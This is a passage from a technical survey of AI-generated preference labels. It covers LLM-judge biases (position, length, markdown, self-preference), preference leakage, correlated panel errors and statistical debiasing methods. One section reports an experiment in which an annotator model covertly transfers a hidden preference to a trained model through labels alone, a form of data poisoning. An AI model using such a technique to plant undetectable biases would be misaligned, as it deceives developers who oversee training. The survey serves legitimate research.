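| Model labels against human labels | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

The differences between the two kinds of label were not statistically significant. Length explains more than half of the advantage over the baseline in summarization, but it affects both kinds of label about equally. For harmlessness, raters judged each response separately. They found 88 percent of responses harmless after training on model labels, 76 percent after training on human labels and 64 percent for the baseline.

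Lee and colleagues also reported that their labeller's choices in summarization matched people's 78 percent of the time, compared with an earlier estimate of 73 to 77 percent agreement between people. The comparison favours the model because they kept only pairs on which the human annotator was highly confident, and these are presumably easier to label.

Later researchers have broadly accepted the result for the tasks tested. In their statistical survey, Liu and colleagues conclude that model feedback can match human feedback in areas such as summarization and dialogue, but they leave open how the annotator's bias affects learning. Lambert describes how developers have since extended the same methods to evaluating models and scoring responses against written rubrics. The experiment used one family of models, now several generations old, and short summaries and chats. Omar and colleagues'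 results vary widely between datasets, which is a reason to repeat the comparison before relying on it for a new task.

### What the labels cost

Lee and colleagues estimated that model labelling was more than ten times cheaper than human labelling, at 2023 prices. Model labelling still costs money, especially when the annotator model has to compare many pairs. In *TaP*, five responses to a prompt form ten pairs, and reading each pair in both orders takes 20 queries. The 27,715 prompts that GPT-4 had written therefore required about 554,000 queries. Jin and colleagues found GPT-4 too expensive to use more widely, so they used open models to label the responses to another 50,929 prompts.

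Low cost can make up for a lot of random error. If an annotator flips a share $e$ of labels at random, the average preference's distance from an even split is multiplied by $1-2e$. To measure a slight preference with the same relative precision, a developer needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels. If a fifth of the labels are flipped, that is about 2.8 times as many, which still saves money if each label costs a tenth as much.

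### What the case assumes

This calculation works only if the errors are mostly random, since extra labels cannot cancel a systematic error. The *TaP* figures allow a rough check. Suppose each pair has one label that careful people would settle on, and annotators depart from it independently of one another. The 78 percent agreement between people then implies that each person gives that label about 88 percent of the time, and the 83 percent agreement between people and models implies about 94 percent for the models. Two such models should agree on 88 percent of items, but the models in *TaP* agreed on 93 percent on average. The calculation ignores ties, which the students could choose, and with only 300 items, chance may explain some of the difference. Still, we would expect such an excess if the models shared some errors.

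Taking a majority vote of several models is another check, because independent errors should largely cancel out. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, reports that a vote of eight untrained judges matched human labels less well than a single 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences. Errors that models share with people are even harder to find. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect these errors, because it uses human labels as its standard.

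The case also assumes that a model that agrees with people on average will produce useful training data. Experiments by Lee and colleagues only partly support this. When they replaced their large labeller with the smallest PaLM 2 model, agreement with people in summarization fell from 78.0 to 62.7 percent, but the trained model's win rate against the baseline fell only from 71 to 68 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Supporters can take this as evidence that training averages out random errors, but it also means that agreement with people was a poor predictor of the trained model's performance in this comparison.

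Reward model accuracy was no better a guide to the quality of the trained models. Reward models trained on human labels predicted held-out human preferences more accurately on all three tasks (79.3 versus 74.2 percent in summarization), yet they did not produce better models. Lee and colleagues also compared two prompts for labelling the same summarization data. The prompt whose labels agreed more with people led to the better trained model, as supporters would predict, even though its reward model was less accurate. The *AIR* experiments described earlier found a similar mismatch between a labeller's benchmark accuracy and the value of its data.

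An average can also hide which annotators' preferences a model matches. On a dataset of judgements about chatbot safety, four models passed Omar and colleagues' test when the researchers pooled all the annotators. When they ran the test separately for 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. The other three, all larger commercial systems, failed among Latinx annotators.

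## The case that model labels carry systematic bias into training

Critics argue that many errors in model labels are systematic and favour long answers, familiar phrasing or text from a related model. The case for using model labels assumes that these errors are mostly random.

### Random flips and bias

Suppose people prefer the first of two responses with probability $P$, and an annotator reproduces their labels but flips a share $e$ of them at random. The annotator then chooses the first response with probability

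$$(1-e)P + e(1-P)$$

With $P = 0.7$ and $e = 0.2$, this is 0.62. The preference is weaker, but it keeps its direction as long as $e$ is below one half. A bias instead adds a term $b$ to the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) + b\big)$$

In this example, an annotator model compares two responses to the same question, one much longer than the other, and adds 0.85 to the reward of the longer one for its length alone. The table gives the share of labels that favour the short response. In the last column, the short response is better by 0.5.

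| Source of the labels | Equally good responses | Short response slightly better |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 62% |
| People, with a fifth of labels flipped at random | 50% | 57% |
| Model with a bias towards length | 30% | 41% |

Random flips never make the labels favour the worse response overall, but the biased model favours it in the last column. Collecting ten times as many labels would make the 41 percent figure more precise without removing the bias.

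DPO passes this error on to the trained model. If 70 percent of the labels for the equally good pair favour the long response, the loss is lowest when the margin is 0.85. With $\beta = 0.1$, this means that the change in the long response's log-probability from the reference model is 8.5 greater than the change in the short one's. Training can therefore make the ratio of the long response's probability to the short one's almost 5,000 times what it was under the reference model, even though people have no preference between them.

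Xia and colleagues define bias broadly, as any difference between the annotator model's preference probability and people's. Under that definition, random label flips also count as bias, since they can turn a probability of 0.7 into 0.62. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which a model is biased if it gives systematically different scores to inputs that differ only in surface features irrelevant to their meaning. A simple test is to write two versions of a response with the same content and see which one the model prefers. Keeping the content the same can be hard, though. One of the paper's edits inserts a plausible academic citation, which a reader might reasonably count as content.

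Most measurements of these biases come from evaluation, where developers use language models, called judges, to compare finished systems. A judge that compares two responses does the same task as an annotator model, so the results are relevant to annotation too.

### Position

*DIAL* (2026) represents position bias by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry model that gives a bonus to the response in one of the two positions. If coming first is worth 1.5 points and response A is better by 0.85, the labeling model picks A 91 percent of the time when A comes first, but only 34 percent when it comes second. If a developer randomizes the order, A wins 63 percent of the time overall, about the same as if there were no position bias but 18 percent of the labels were flipped at random. Position bias therefore behaves like noise when the order is random. It becomes systematic if one kind of response usually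 comes first, for example because a pipeline always lists the larger model's answer before the smaller one's.

Position bias can still add a lot of noise to the labels. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare pairs of responses in both orders. The winner changed with the order in 55.4 percent of cases overall and 78.8 percent for Gemma. Random inconsistency alone can't explain these rates, because if a judge picks response A with probability $p$ regardless of order, two independent verdicts differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never above one half.

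Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found almost no position bias in five somewhat newer models, among them Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. He showed each model two identical responses, and the share of verdicts for the first exceeded the share for the second by at most 0.04. But a model can easily recognize identical texts and call a tie, so the test may miss position bias in pairs whose responses differ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used pairs with different responses, and all nine of his judges somewhat preferred the first, even though the prompt warned against it.

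The direction of position bias also varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), when a judge's verdict on two summaries depended on their order, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever summary came second in 794 of 908 cases, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 273 of 329. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), however, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. This is weak evidence because the sample is so small, but it suggests that a correction estimated on one task may not work on another.

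### Length and style

Randomizing the order of responses does not correct a preference for length or style, because a response has the same length and style in either position. To measure length bias, Soumik used 50 pairs in which one response was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, with no added substance. To measure style bias, he used pairs with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, which produces headings, bold text and bullet points. An unbiased judge should call a tie in both cases. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted response minus the share for the other one.

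| Judge | Length | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Three of the judges clearly favoured length. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured brevity by a net six pairs out of 50, which may be chance. All five usually recognized when extra length was useful. In another 25 pairs, where Soumik had cut one response short, each preferred the complete one at least 88 percent of the time.

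Instructions can also reduce length bias. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) gave six judges a detailed rubric and found that the judges did not consistently favour longer answers. Factual errors caused some of the sharpest drops in the scores they gave.

A model's preference for markdown would not be a bias relative to human labels if people shared it. Soumik checked this with two human annotators, who on average preferred markdown in 57 percent of 30 pairs. On the same pairs, GPT-4o preferred markdown 53 percent of the time, and the other four judges preferred it 73 to 97 percent of the time. Most of the gaps between the judges and the annotators are large, although the human sample is small.

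Style bias extends to individual phrases. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, October 2026) studied the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", whose English form readers often cite as a mark of chatbot writing. Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as human writers. The phrase is useful when someone might believe X. For example, telling a user that the bottleneck is not the processor but the disk helps if they have upgraded the processor without any benefit, but the contrast is optional if nobody has mentioned the processor. Of 307 uses by the models, 52.8 percent were optional and 1.3 percent were wrong.

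Peng and colleagues then rewrote the sentences and had evaluators compare each original with its rewrites. One rewrite reversed the order to "Y, not X", and another kept only Y. Three of five reward models favoured the original over the reversed order in 68 to 77 percent of optional cases, excluding ties. Among pairs with equal scores for general quality, the same three models favoured the original in 73 to 78 percent, so differences in general quality do not explain the preference. A fourth model had a weaker preference for the original, and the fifth favoured the reversed order.

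Two language models also compared the versions, on a scale where 0.5 is a tie and 1 is a clear preference for the original. Where the context gave no reason to mention X, Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 0.630 against the version with only Y and 0.563 against the reversed order. GPT-6.1-sol showed almost no preference, averaging 0.519 and 0.517. Neither model favoured the phrase more when it was needed. In commentary on Lionel Messi's World Cup title, the judge called the original sentence "slightly odd logically" but preferred it for its flow and passion. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had also sorted the phrases into needed and optional uses. People audited the sorting, but errors in it could still hide a real difference between the two groups.

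### Self-preference

Self-preference is an annotator model's tendency to favour its own text or that of related models. It is hard to measure because a strong model may prefer its own family's answers because they are better.

Awuni and colleagues separate the two by testing whether a model family's responses do better with a judge from that family than with the other three judges. The judges differed in size from the models that wrote the responses, so no model judged its own text. Each of the four judges compared responses to 194 prompts. The table shows the average support for each family's responses, where 1 means winning every comparison and a tie counts as half a win.

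| Responses from | Support from same-family judge | Average support from other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 |

(Differences come from unrounded values.) Comparing how one judge treats its own family and the others would mislead here, because the result also depends on the quality of the responses. The Qwen judge gave other families an average of 0.460, which is 0.16 less than it gave Qwen, but more than half of that gap reflects the quality of Qwen's responses. The Yi judge appears unbiased because it gave Yi's responses slightly less support than those of other families, but Yi's responses were weak and the other judges supported them even less.

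The average difference is 6.7 percentage points. To check whether quality explained this difference, Awuni and colleagues added human verdicts to their statistical model for the pairs on which two annotators agreed, and the effect of family stayed about the same. A judge gave the tokens in its own family's text about twice the probability, on average, that it gave those in other text. Controlling for this familiarity reduced the effect of family by 61 percent, although Awuni and colleagues caution that this does not prove familiarity is the cause.

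*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no self-preference in a task designed to remove differences in style. Most judges gave higher scores to their own selections of narratives, but the effect disappeared after controlling for the quality of the selections and how harshly each judge scored. That fits the familiarity explanation, because a judge has little to recognize once the style is gone. Telling judges who had made a selection did bias them, most often by raising the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowering the scores of those labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had made them. Developers can easily avoid this bias by leaving model names out of the prompt.

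### Preference leakage

Developers often use models from one family at several stages of a project. If one model produces the training data and a related model judges the result, the trained model may score well because it has picked up features that the judge rates highly. Li, Sun and colleagues call this problem preference leakage in their 2025 paper *Preference Leakage*, and note that GPT-4 has often filled both roles in popular benchmarks and studies. The final evaluation can't reveal the bias in such cases, because the bias raises the score.

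Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each respond to 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of responses, then had the three large models judge the copies against one another. Their leakage score compares a copy's win rate under the model that wrote its training responses with its average win rate under that model and one other judge. The score is the difference as a percentage of the average. If the copy trained on GPT-4o's responses wins 60 percent of the time when GPT-4o judges and 40 percent when Gemini judges, the average is 50 percent and the score is 20 percent.

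The leakage score was 23.6 percent for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4 percent for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so leakage does not occur between every pair of models. It also weakened as the judge became less closely related. For the GPT-4o and Gemini copies, the score fell to 8.9 percent with GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges, and to 2.8 percent with the older GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Leakage can also pass through an intermediate model, as the score was around 20 percent when a fine-tuned Mistral copy wrote the data for a second copy.

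The judges could not reliably tell which responses came from the copies trained on their own text, but a small text classifier identified the source of a response 82.4 percent of the time, so the copies had acquired recognizable features. In a further test with the newer Gemini 2.0 as a judge, rewriting responses to remove their style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini copies from 17.5 to 9.0 percent, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8 percent. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics problems.

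### Why panels help less than their size suggests

A developer might hope to cancel these biases by having several models vote, but a vote does not cancel errors that the models share. Kohli measures the loss with a formula from survey sampling. If $k$ annotators have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between pairs, the panel is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

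independent votes. With no correlation, this equals $k$. With perfect correlation, it equals 1, however many annotators vote.

Kohli tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, on 1,000 items that asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that above 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member. It would have been right about 94 percent of the time if the models' errors had been independent.

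The result was similar for 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench. The nine models were worth 1.99 votes, and the panel scored 92.7 percent, while its best member scored 95.5 percent. A panel can still be useful, because a developer needs correct labels to find out which member is best. Kohli notes earlier work in which panels beat the average individual judge.

Choosing models from different companies did not help much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.603, higher than the 0.437 between the two OpenAI models. A panel with the best model from each family was worth only 1.93 votes. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456.

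Some correlation between the models' errors is natural, since some items are hard for everyone. Kohli grouped the items by how much people disagreed about them. Using three groups explained only 6.8 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent errors, and using ten explained 13.5 percent. This adjustment would miss any items that are easy for people but hard for every model.

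Shared errors also make unanimous verdicts less reliable. All nine models agreed on 319 of the sentence items and were wrong on 9.1 percent of them, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, try to identify such cases without human labels. They model the log-odds that judge $j$ prefers response A for item $i$ under condition $c$, such as a reversed order or a stricter rubric:

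$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{ijc}) = a_j q_i + b_j + \delta_c + \kappa_{jc} + \epsilon_{ijc}$$

Here $q_i$ is the panel's underlying preference on the item, $a_j$ is how strongly the judge responds to it, and $b_j$ is the judge's general leaning towards A. The condition shifts the whole panel by $\delta_c$ and this judge by a further $\kappa_{jc}$, and $\epsilon_{ijc}$ is noise. The model can separate position bias from random variation. But it estimates $q_i$ from the judges' own judgments, so if they all favour markdown, that preference becomes part of $q_i$ and looks like quality.

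Ba and colleagues give each verdict a risk score based on how uncertain the judges are, how much they differ from the rest of the panel and how sensitive they are to changes in condition. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on responses from two models, the majority of a 17-model panel was wrong 34.3 percent of the time. In the half of verdicts with the lowest risk scores, it was still wrong 19.5 percent of the time. The score helps developers decide which pairs to send to people, but it misses many errors.

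### From the labels into the trained model

A biased label matters only if the trained model learns from it, and the clearest demonstration that this happens uses an artificial bias. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 7B write five continuations of a list of numbers. A second copy of the model acted as annotator, with an instruction to love a particular animal, such as cats, although the numbers had nothing to do with animals. The researchers calculated how much this instruction raised the probability of each continuation, using a log-ratio of two probabilities like the score in *Dr. SoW*. The continuation with the largest increase became the chosen response, and the one with the smallest became the rejected response.

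After training on these pairs, the model gave a higher probability to the annotator's animal when asked for its favourite. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses, the model's preference for that animal fell below a control model's. Both versions used the same texts, so the difference must come from the labels. In some cases, a second round of labelling and training strengthened the effect.

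This shows that labels alone can carry a bias the developer would never find by reading the data, but not how often this happens in practice. The annotator and the trained model were copies of the same network, the effect varied between animals, and the procedure used exact probabilities to select the extremes among five continuations. Most annotator models instead give a written verdict, and the researchers describe their tests with written verdicts as preliminary.

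A model can also change during training for reasons unrelated to the annotator's bias, such as learning the expected format. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) controls for this in a similar reinforcement learning experiment by training two models with judges that favour different animals. It measures transfer as half the difference between the changes in the two models' preferences, which cancels any change the models share.

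Li and colleagues provide evidence from ordinary labels. In one version of their leakage experiment, they fine-tuned Mistral on text written by people, then used DPO on preference pairs labelled by GPT-4o or Gemini. The leakage score was 5.2 percent, compared with 23.6 percent after fine-tuning on responses the two models had written. Li and colleagues suggest that training on pairs is less prone to contamination than supervised fine-tuning. Another possible explanation is that the annotators passed on much less of their style because they contributed only verdicts in the DPO version. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it changed both the training method and what the annotators contributed. Under either explanation, the bias from labels was smaller but still present.

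The effects may be stronger if a developer selects responses by score. In an experiment reported in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, researchers added biased features to answers, kept the highest-scoring version for each of 50 questions, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on data that included these answers. The model learned to imitate the features, and its answers to 92 new questions got higher scores from a GPT judge. The training data consisted of single answers, so the experiment does not test preference pairs.

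Peng and colleagues found that "not X, but Y" was more common after supervised fine-tuning than before in all five families of open models they examined. In the two families with a DPO version available, it was more common still after DPO. In real preference data, chosen responses were also more likely than rejected ones to contain the phrase, by 14.7 percent in the Tülu 3 data and 26.5 percent in the OLMo 2 data.

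These comparisons use existing models, so something else in the data may have caused the increase. Peng and colleagues call for controlled retraining to find out. The effect also leaves much of the original puzzle unexplained, since ten of the twelve open models they tested used the phrase less often than people do. The models that use it heavily are mainly commercial ones, whose training data are not public.

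### What order swapping and better prompts achieve

Defenders of model labels reply that developers can reduce many of these biases with better procedures. Soumik tested several on 400 comparisons with human labels. In the most successful, the judge reasoned step by step and scored five criteria, with the responses shown in both orders, and the result was a tie if the two verdicts differed. Agreement with the human labels rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4, 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.5 for Llama 3.3, although the last gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were smaller and not significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0 percent agreement, the highest of any combination of model and procedure, at about a fifteenth of the cost of Claude with the same procedure.

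Part of this gain may come from ties. The human labels included ties, so a judge that declares more of them can match people more often without getting better at choosing a winner. Ties also yield no preference pairs for training. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, the same rule would turn 55.4 percent of comparisons into ties. They point out that this removes the effect of position but also discards any real preference the judge had on those pairs.

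Swapping the order of the two responses cannot remove the other biases. Soumik's scores for markdown and the family preference found by Awuni and colleagues are both averages over the two orders, so they show what remains after swapping. Rubrics can also introduce another position bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that scores depend on the order in which a prompt lists the criteria, which swapping the responses does not change.

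Better prompts did little to reduce preference leakage. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 on human-labelled comparisons in which one response came from a model trained on GPT-4's output. GPT-4 wrongly favoured that response 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly favoured the other. The gap was 18.3 points with a prompt meant to reduce the bias, 18.7 when the responses were paraphrased and 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning. Only adjusting the scores based on a separate set of examples reduced the gap substantially, to 7.3 points. Xia and colleagues instead correct for bias during training, using a smaller set of human labels to estimate the annotator model's bias and subtract it from the DPO loss.

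## How much human labelling is still needed

A developer can combine human and model labels. An annotator model labels a large set of pairs, people label a small random sample, and the developer uses the sample to estimate the model's bias and subtract it. Much of the dispute over labelling depends on how well this works. If a few hundred human labels are enough to correct a large model-labelled set, the biases are manageable, but if the correction takes tens of thousands, much of the saving disappears.

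### Correcting a single percentage

Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a growing literature that applies it to evaluating AI systems. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer of two responses. An annotator model picks the longer one in 68 percent of 10,000 pairs. On a separate random sample of 500 pairs, the model again picks the longer one 68 percent of the time, but people pick it only 55 percent of the time. The model's figure is 13 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 68 − 13 = 55 percent. Pooling the 500 human labels with the 10,000 model labels would give 67.4 percent, which leaves nearly all of the bias.

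The 500 human labels alone would also have given 55 percent. The model labels can only make the estimate more precise, and whether they do depends on how often the model and people disagree about individual pairs. If they disagree on a share $d$ of pairs and the bias is $b$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{10{,}000} + \frac{d - b^2}{500}}$$

The first term is tiny because the model labelled so many pairs. The second comes from the human sample and dominates the result.

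| Method | 95% interval around 55% | Number of human labels with the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 50.6 to 59.4 | 500 |
| Correction, 15% disagreement | 51.7 to 58.3 | 860 |
| Correction, 25% disagreement | 50.7 to 59.3 | 507 |
| Correction, 40% disagreement | 49.5 to 60.5 | 314 |

At 25 percent disagreement, the 10,000 model labels are worth about seven human labels. At 40 percent, the developer would do better to discard them. A refinement called power tuning gives the model labels only partial weight. At 25 percent disagreement, the best weight is about one half, which makes the combined data worth about 660 human labels.

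### Debiased DPO

Xia and colleagues apply the same correction to the DPO loss. Their method, debiased DPO, has four steps:

1. The annotator model labels $N$ pairs, and the developer computes the average DPO loss on them.
2. People label $n$ other pairs, and the annotator model labels these too.
3. For each of the $n$ pairs, the developer computes the loss with the model's label and again with the human label, and takes the difference.
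4. The developer subtracts the average difference from the loss in the first step, and trains the model on the result.

With $\ell(Z)$ for the DPO loss of a pair under the human label $Z$, and $\hat{Z}$ for the model's label, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+N} \ell(\hat{Z}_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big[\ell(\hat{Z}_i) - \ell(Z_i)\big]$$

Pairs on which the two labels agree add nothing to the correction. Where the labels disagree, the two losses differ by the margin. In the South African example, the loss was 0.47 with the Ramaphosa answer as the chosen response and 0.97 with the labels swapped. If the annotator model chose Ramaphosa and a person chose Zuma, the difference is −0.5, and subtracting it adds 0.5 to the loss. This penalty grows as the trained model moves further towards the annotator model's choice. The formula can also lead to overfitting. Ordinary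 DPO loss cannot fall below zero, but this loss can keep falling as the trained model moves towards the person's choice on the disputed pairs. Training for a long time on a few human labels could therefore give those pairs far too much influence.

The weight $w_i$ adjusts for differences between the model that wrote the large set and the model that wrote the human-labelled set. It is the joint probability of a pair's two responses under the first model, divided by their joint probability under the second. If each response is twice as probable under the first model, the pair has a weight of 4. Every weight is 1 when the same model wrote both sets.

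Xia and colleagues prove a bound on how far the result falls short of the best possible model. The human sample contributes a term proportional to $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $\nu$ is the rate at which the annotator model and people disagree and $n$ is the number of human labels. By this formula, 400 human labels at 4 percent disagreement do as well as 10,000 without an annotator model. The formula shows how the number of labels needed scales with disagreement, but the actual saving can be much smaller. At 25 percent disagreement, 500 labels should do as well as 2,000, but in the length example they did only as well as 507.

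### What the experiments tested

To imitate an annotator model, Xia and colleagues took labelled pairs and flipped 40 percent of the labels at random. They restored the true labels for a random fifth of the pairs. They tested the method on writing positive film reviews, summarizing forum posts and answering single questions (dialogue). The models they trained had at most 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives win rates against the model before DPO for reviews, and against the datasets' own responses for summaries and dialogue.

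| Task | Ordinary DPO on the mixed labels | Debiased DPO | Ordinary DPO on all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summarization | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, with a weak annotator model | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The first three rows show near-complete repair of random flips, which are noise, whereas the method is meant to remove bias. The last row is a better test because a real model, Qwen3-1.7B, supplied the weak labels. The much larger Qwen3-30B stood in for people, and the two models agreed on 62 percent of pairs. In this test, debiased DPO closed about 60 percent of the gap between the mixed labels and the true ones, compared with 92 percent in the dialogue test with random flips. The "true" labels for the reviews also came from a model, GPT-4o-mini.

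More seriously, Xia and colleagues did not compare their method with DPO on the human-labelled fifth alone. In the length example, model labels with 40 percent disagreement made the estimate worse than human labels alone. The human-labelled fifth may therefore account for most of the improvement, and the experiments cannot show how much the model labels added.

The same researchers also correct for annotator model errors in identity preference optimization (IPO), which raises the probability that the trained model's responses beat the reference model's, without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. The trained model writes new responses throughout training, and the annotator model compares them with the reference model's. The developer then subtracts the average difference between model and human labels on the stored human pairs, weighted by how probable those responses are under the current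 models. In theory this version is more robust, because its bound contains the product of the errors in the annotator model and the errors in these weights, so accuracy in one limits the effect of errors in the other.

In practice, the corrected version of IPO did less well, winning 71.7 percent of summarization comparisons, against 66.2 percent for uncorrected IPO and 85.3 percent with all true labels. A simpler form of IPO that trains on stored pairs reached 73.1 percent without correction. Giving the human labels extra weight raised the corrected version to 77.6 percent, another sign that much of the gain came from the human labels. For image generators, *DeDPO* (2026) reports that a similar correction to DPO matched or exceeded training on fully human-labelled data.

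### When to leave some bias in

More model labels can't reduce the error indefinitely. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a correction which removes all the bias still leaves a variance proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of human labels, unless the human and model labels are perfectly correlated. In the length example with 25 percent disagreement, the standard error with 500 human labels cannot fall below 1.9 points, however many pairs the model labels.

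They propose removing only part of the bias when the human sample is too noisy to justify more. With a bias of $B$ and a variance floor of $S/n$, the best share to remove is

$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

For the bias of 13 points, the developer should apply 98 percent of the correction. With only 20 human labels, that share drops to about 65 percent. If the bias were 1 point and there were 500 human labels, the share would be about a fifth.

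Under this formula, human labels are unnecessary for correction when the bias is small compared with the noise in any human sample the developer could afford. But establishing that the bias is small also takes human labels. At 25 percent disagreement, measuring the bias with a standard error of 1 point takes about 2,500 pairs labelled by both a human and the model. Confirming that an annotator model needs no correction can therefore take more human labels than correcting a badly biased one.

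Frankel and colleagues estimate the bias during training and adjust the correction as they go. They report better results than earlier correction methods, including when training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on UltraFeedback. GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's labels, so that experiment presumably tests using one model's labels to correct another's.

Developers can also extend a small set of labels to more pairs. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) does this with a probe, which predicts labels from a language model's internal activations. Four people compared the resulting models with models trained on 50,000 original labels. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on probe labels won 21 percent of comparisons and lost 65 percent with DPO, but won 76 percent with IPO. The evaluation covered only 250 response pairs in all,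 but it suggests that the number of human labels a developer needs depends partly on how well the training method tolerates wrong labels.

### Combining people and models in Skywork-Reward-V2

The methods above correct the annotator model's labels without changing the model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) instead used human labels to guide the annotator models in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and selected 26 million to train a series of reward models.

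People labelled a "gold" set under a strict protocol. They saw notes from language models on what a good response to each prompt required, had to check facts with a search engine, and could consult language models but made the final decision themselves. Annotator models labelled a larger "silver" set, using similar gold pairs as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on the silver labels, tested it on the gold ones, and used the results to choose what to label next. For each gold pair the model got wrong, they retrieved eight similar unlabelled pairs. For a pair it got right, they retrieved four if its confidence was 0.6 and one if it was 0.9. After eight rounds, reward models and annotator models filtered the remaining millions of pairs without further human labelling.

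To compare ways of labelling, the researchers relabelled the gold set and measured agreement with its original human labels.

| Labelling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Models only | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| People and models | 87% | 77% |
| People and models, with similar gold pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

The often-cited figures of 75, 81 and 93 percent are for objective pairs, whose labels are uncontroversial. On subjective pairs, models alone scored 13 points lower than people alone, and adding models to human work raised the score by only one point until the researchers also supplied examples. This suggests that human labels are hardest to replace when the answer isn't a matter of fact.

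None of these figures measures accuracy directly. The original labels, which serve as the standard, came from people working with model-written notes, search engines and language models, so the combined methods resemble the process that produced them. People without those tools followed a different process, which may partly explain their lower score. The examples also came from the gold set, so they may have conveyed its particular conventions as well as improving judgement.

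In the first round, filtering extra data with annotator models alone raised the reward models' average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. In a further experiment, unaided people raised the score by 0.4 points, people with the model-written notes by 1.1, and people using the full protocol by 3.2. Human labelling was valuable here mostly because people could check facts and run code, and unaided human judgement added little more than models did. However, a reward model's benchmark score can be a poor guide to the performance of models trained with it.

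Liu and colleagues say that their approach depends heavily on human annotation, though they could not afford to try fully automatic labelling at scale with the latest reasoning models of the time. The early rounds used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so stronger models might now narrow the gap between automatic and human labelling. The human share of the labelling was already small. Fewer than 20 people produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, about 100,000 in total, at 10 to 70 cents each.

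### Sending doubtful pairs to people

Developers can also spend a limited human budget on the pairs that an annotator model is most likely to get wrong. This requires an estimate of reliability for each pair before anyone knows the right label. For panels of models, Ba and colleagues base their risk score on the judges' uncertainty, their differences from the rest of the panel and their sensitivity to changed conditions. They convert each of these to a percentile $z$ among comparable items, and the risk is

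$$1 - \big[(1-z_1)(1-z_2)(1-z_3)\big]^{1/3}$$

In one example, four of five judges chose the wrong response. The percentiles were 0.983, 0.967 and 0.833, which give a risk of 0.955, so the pair would go to a person despite the judges' strong agreement.

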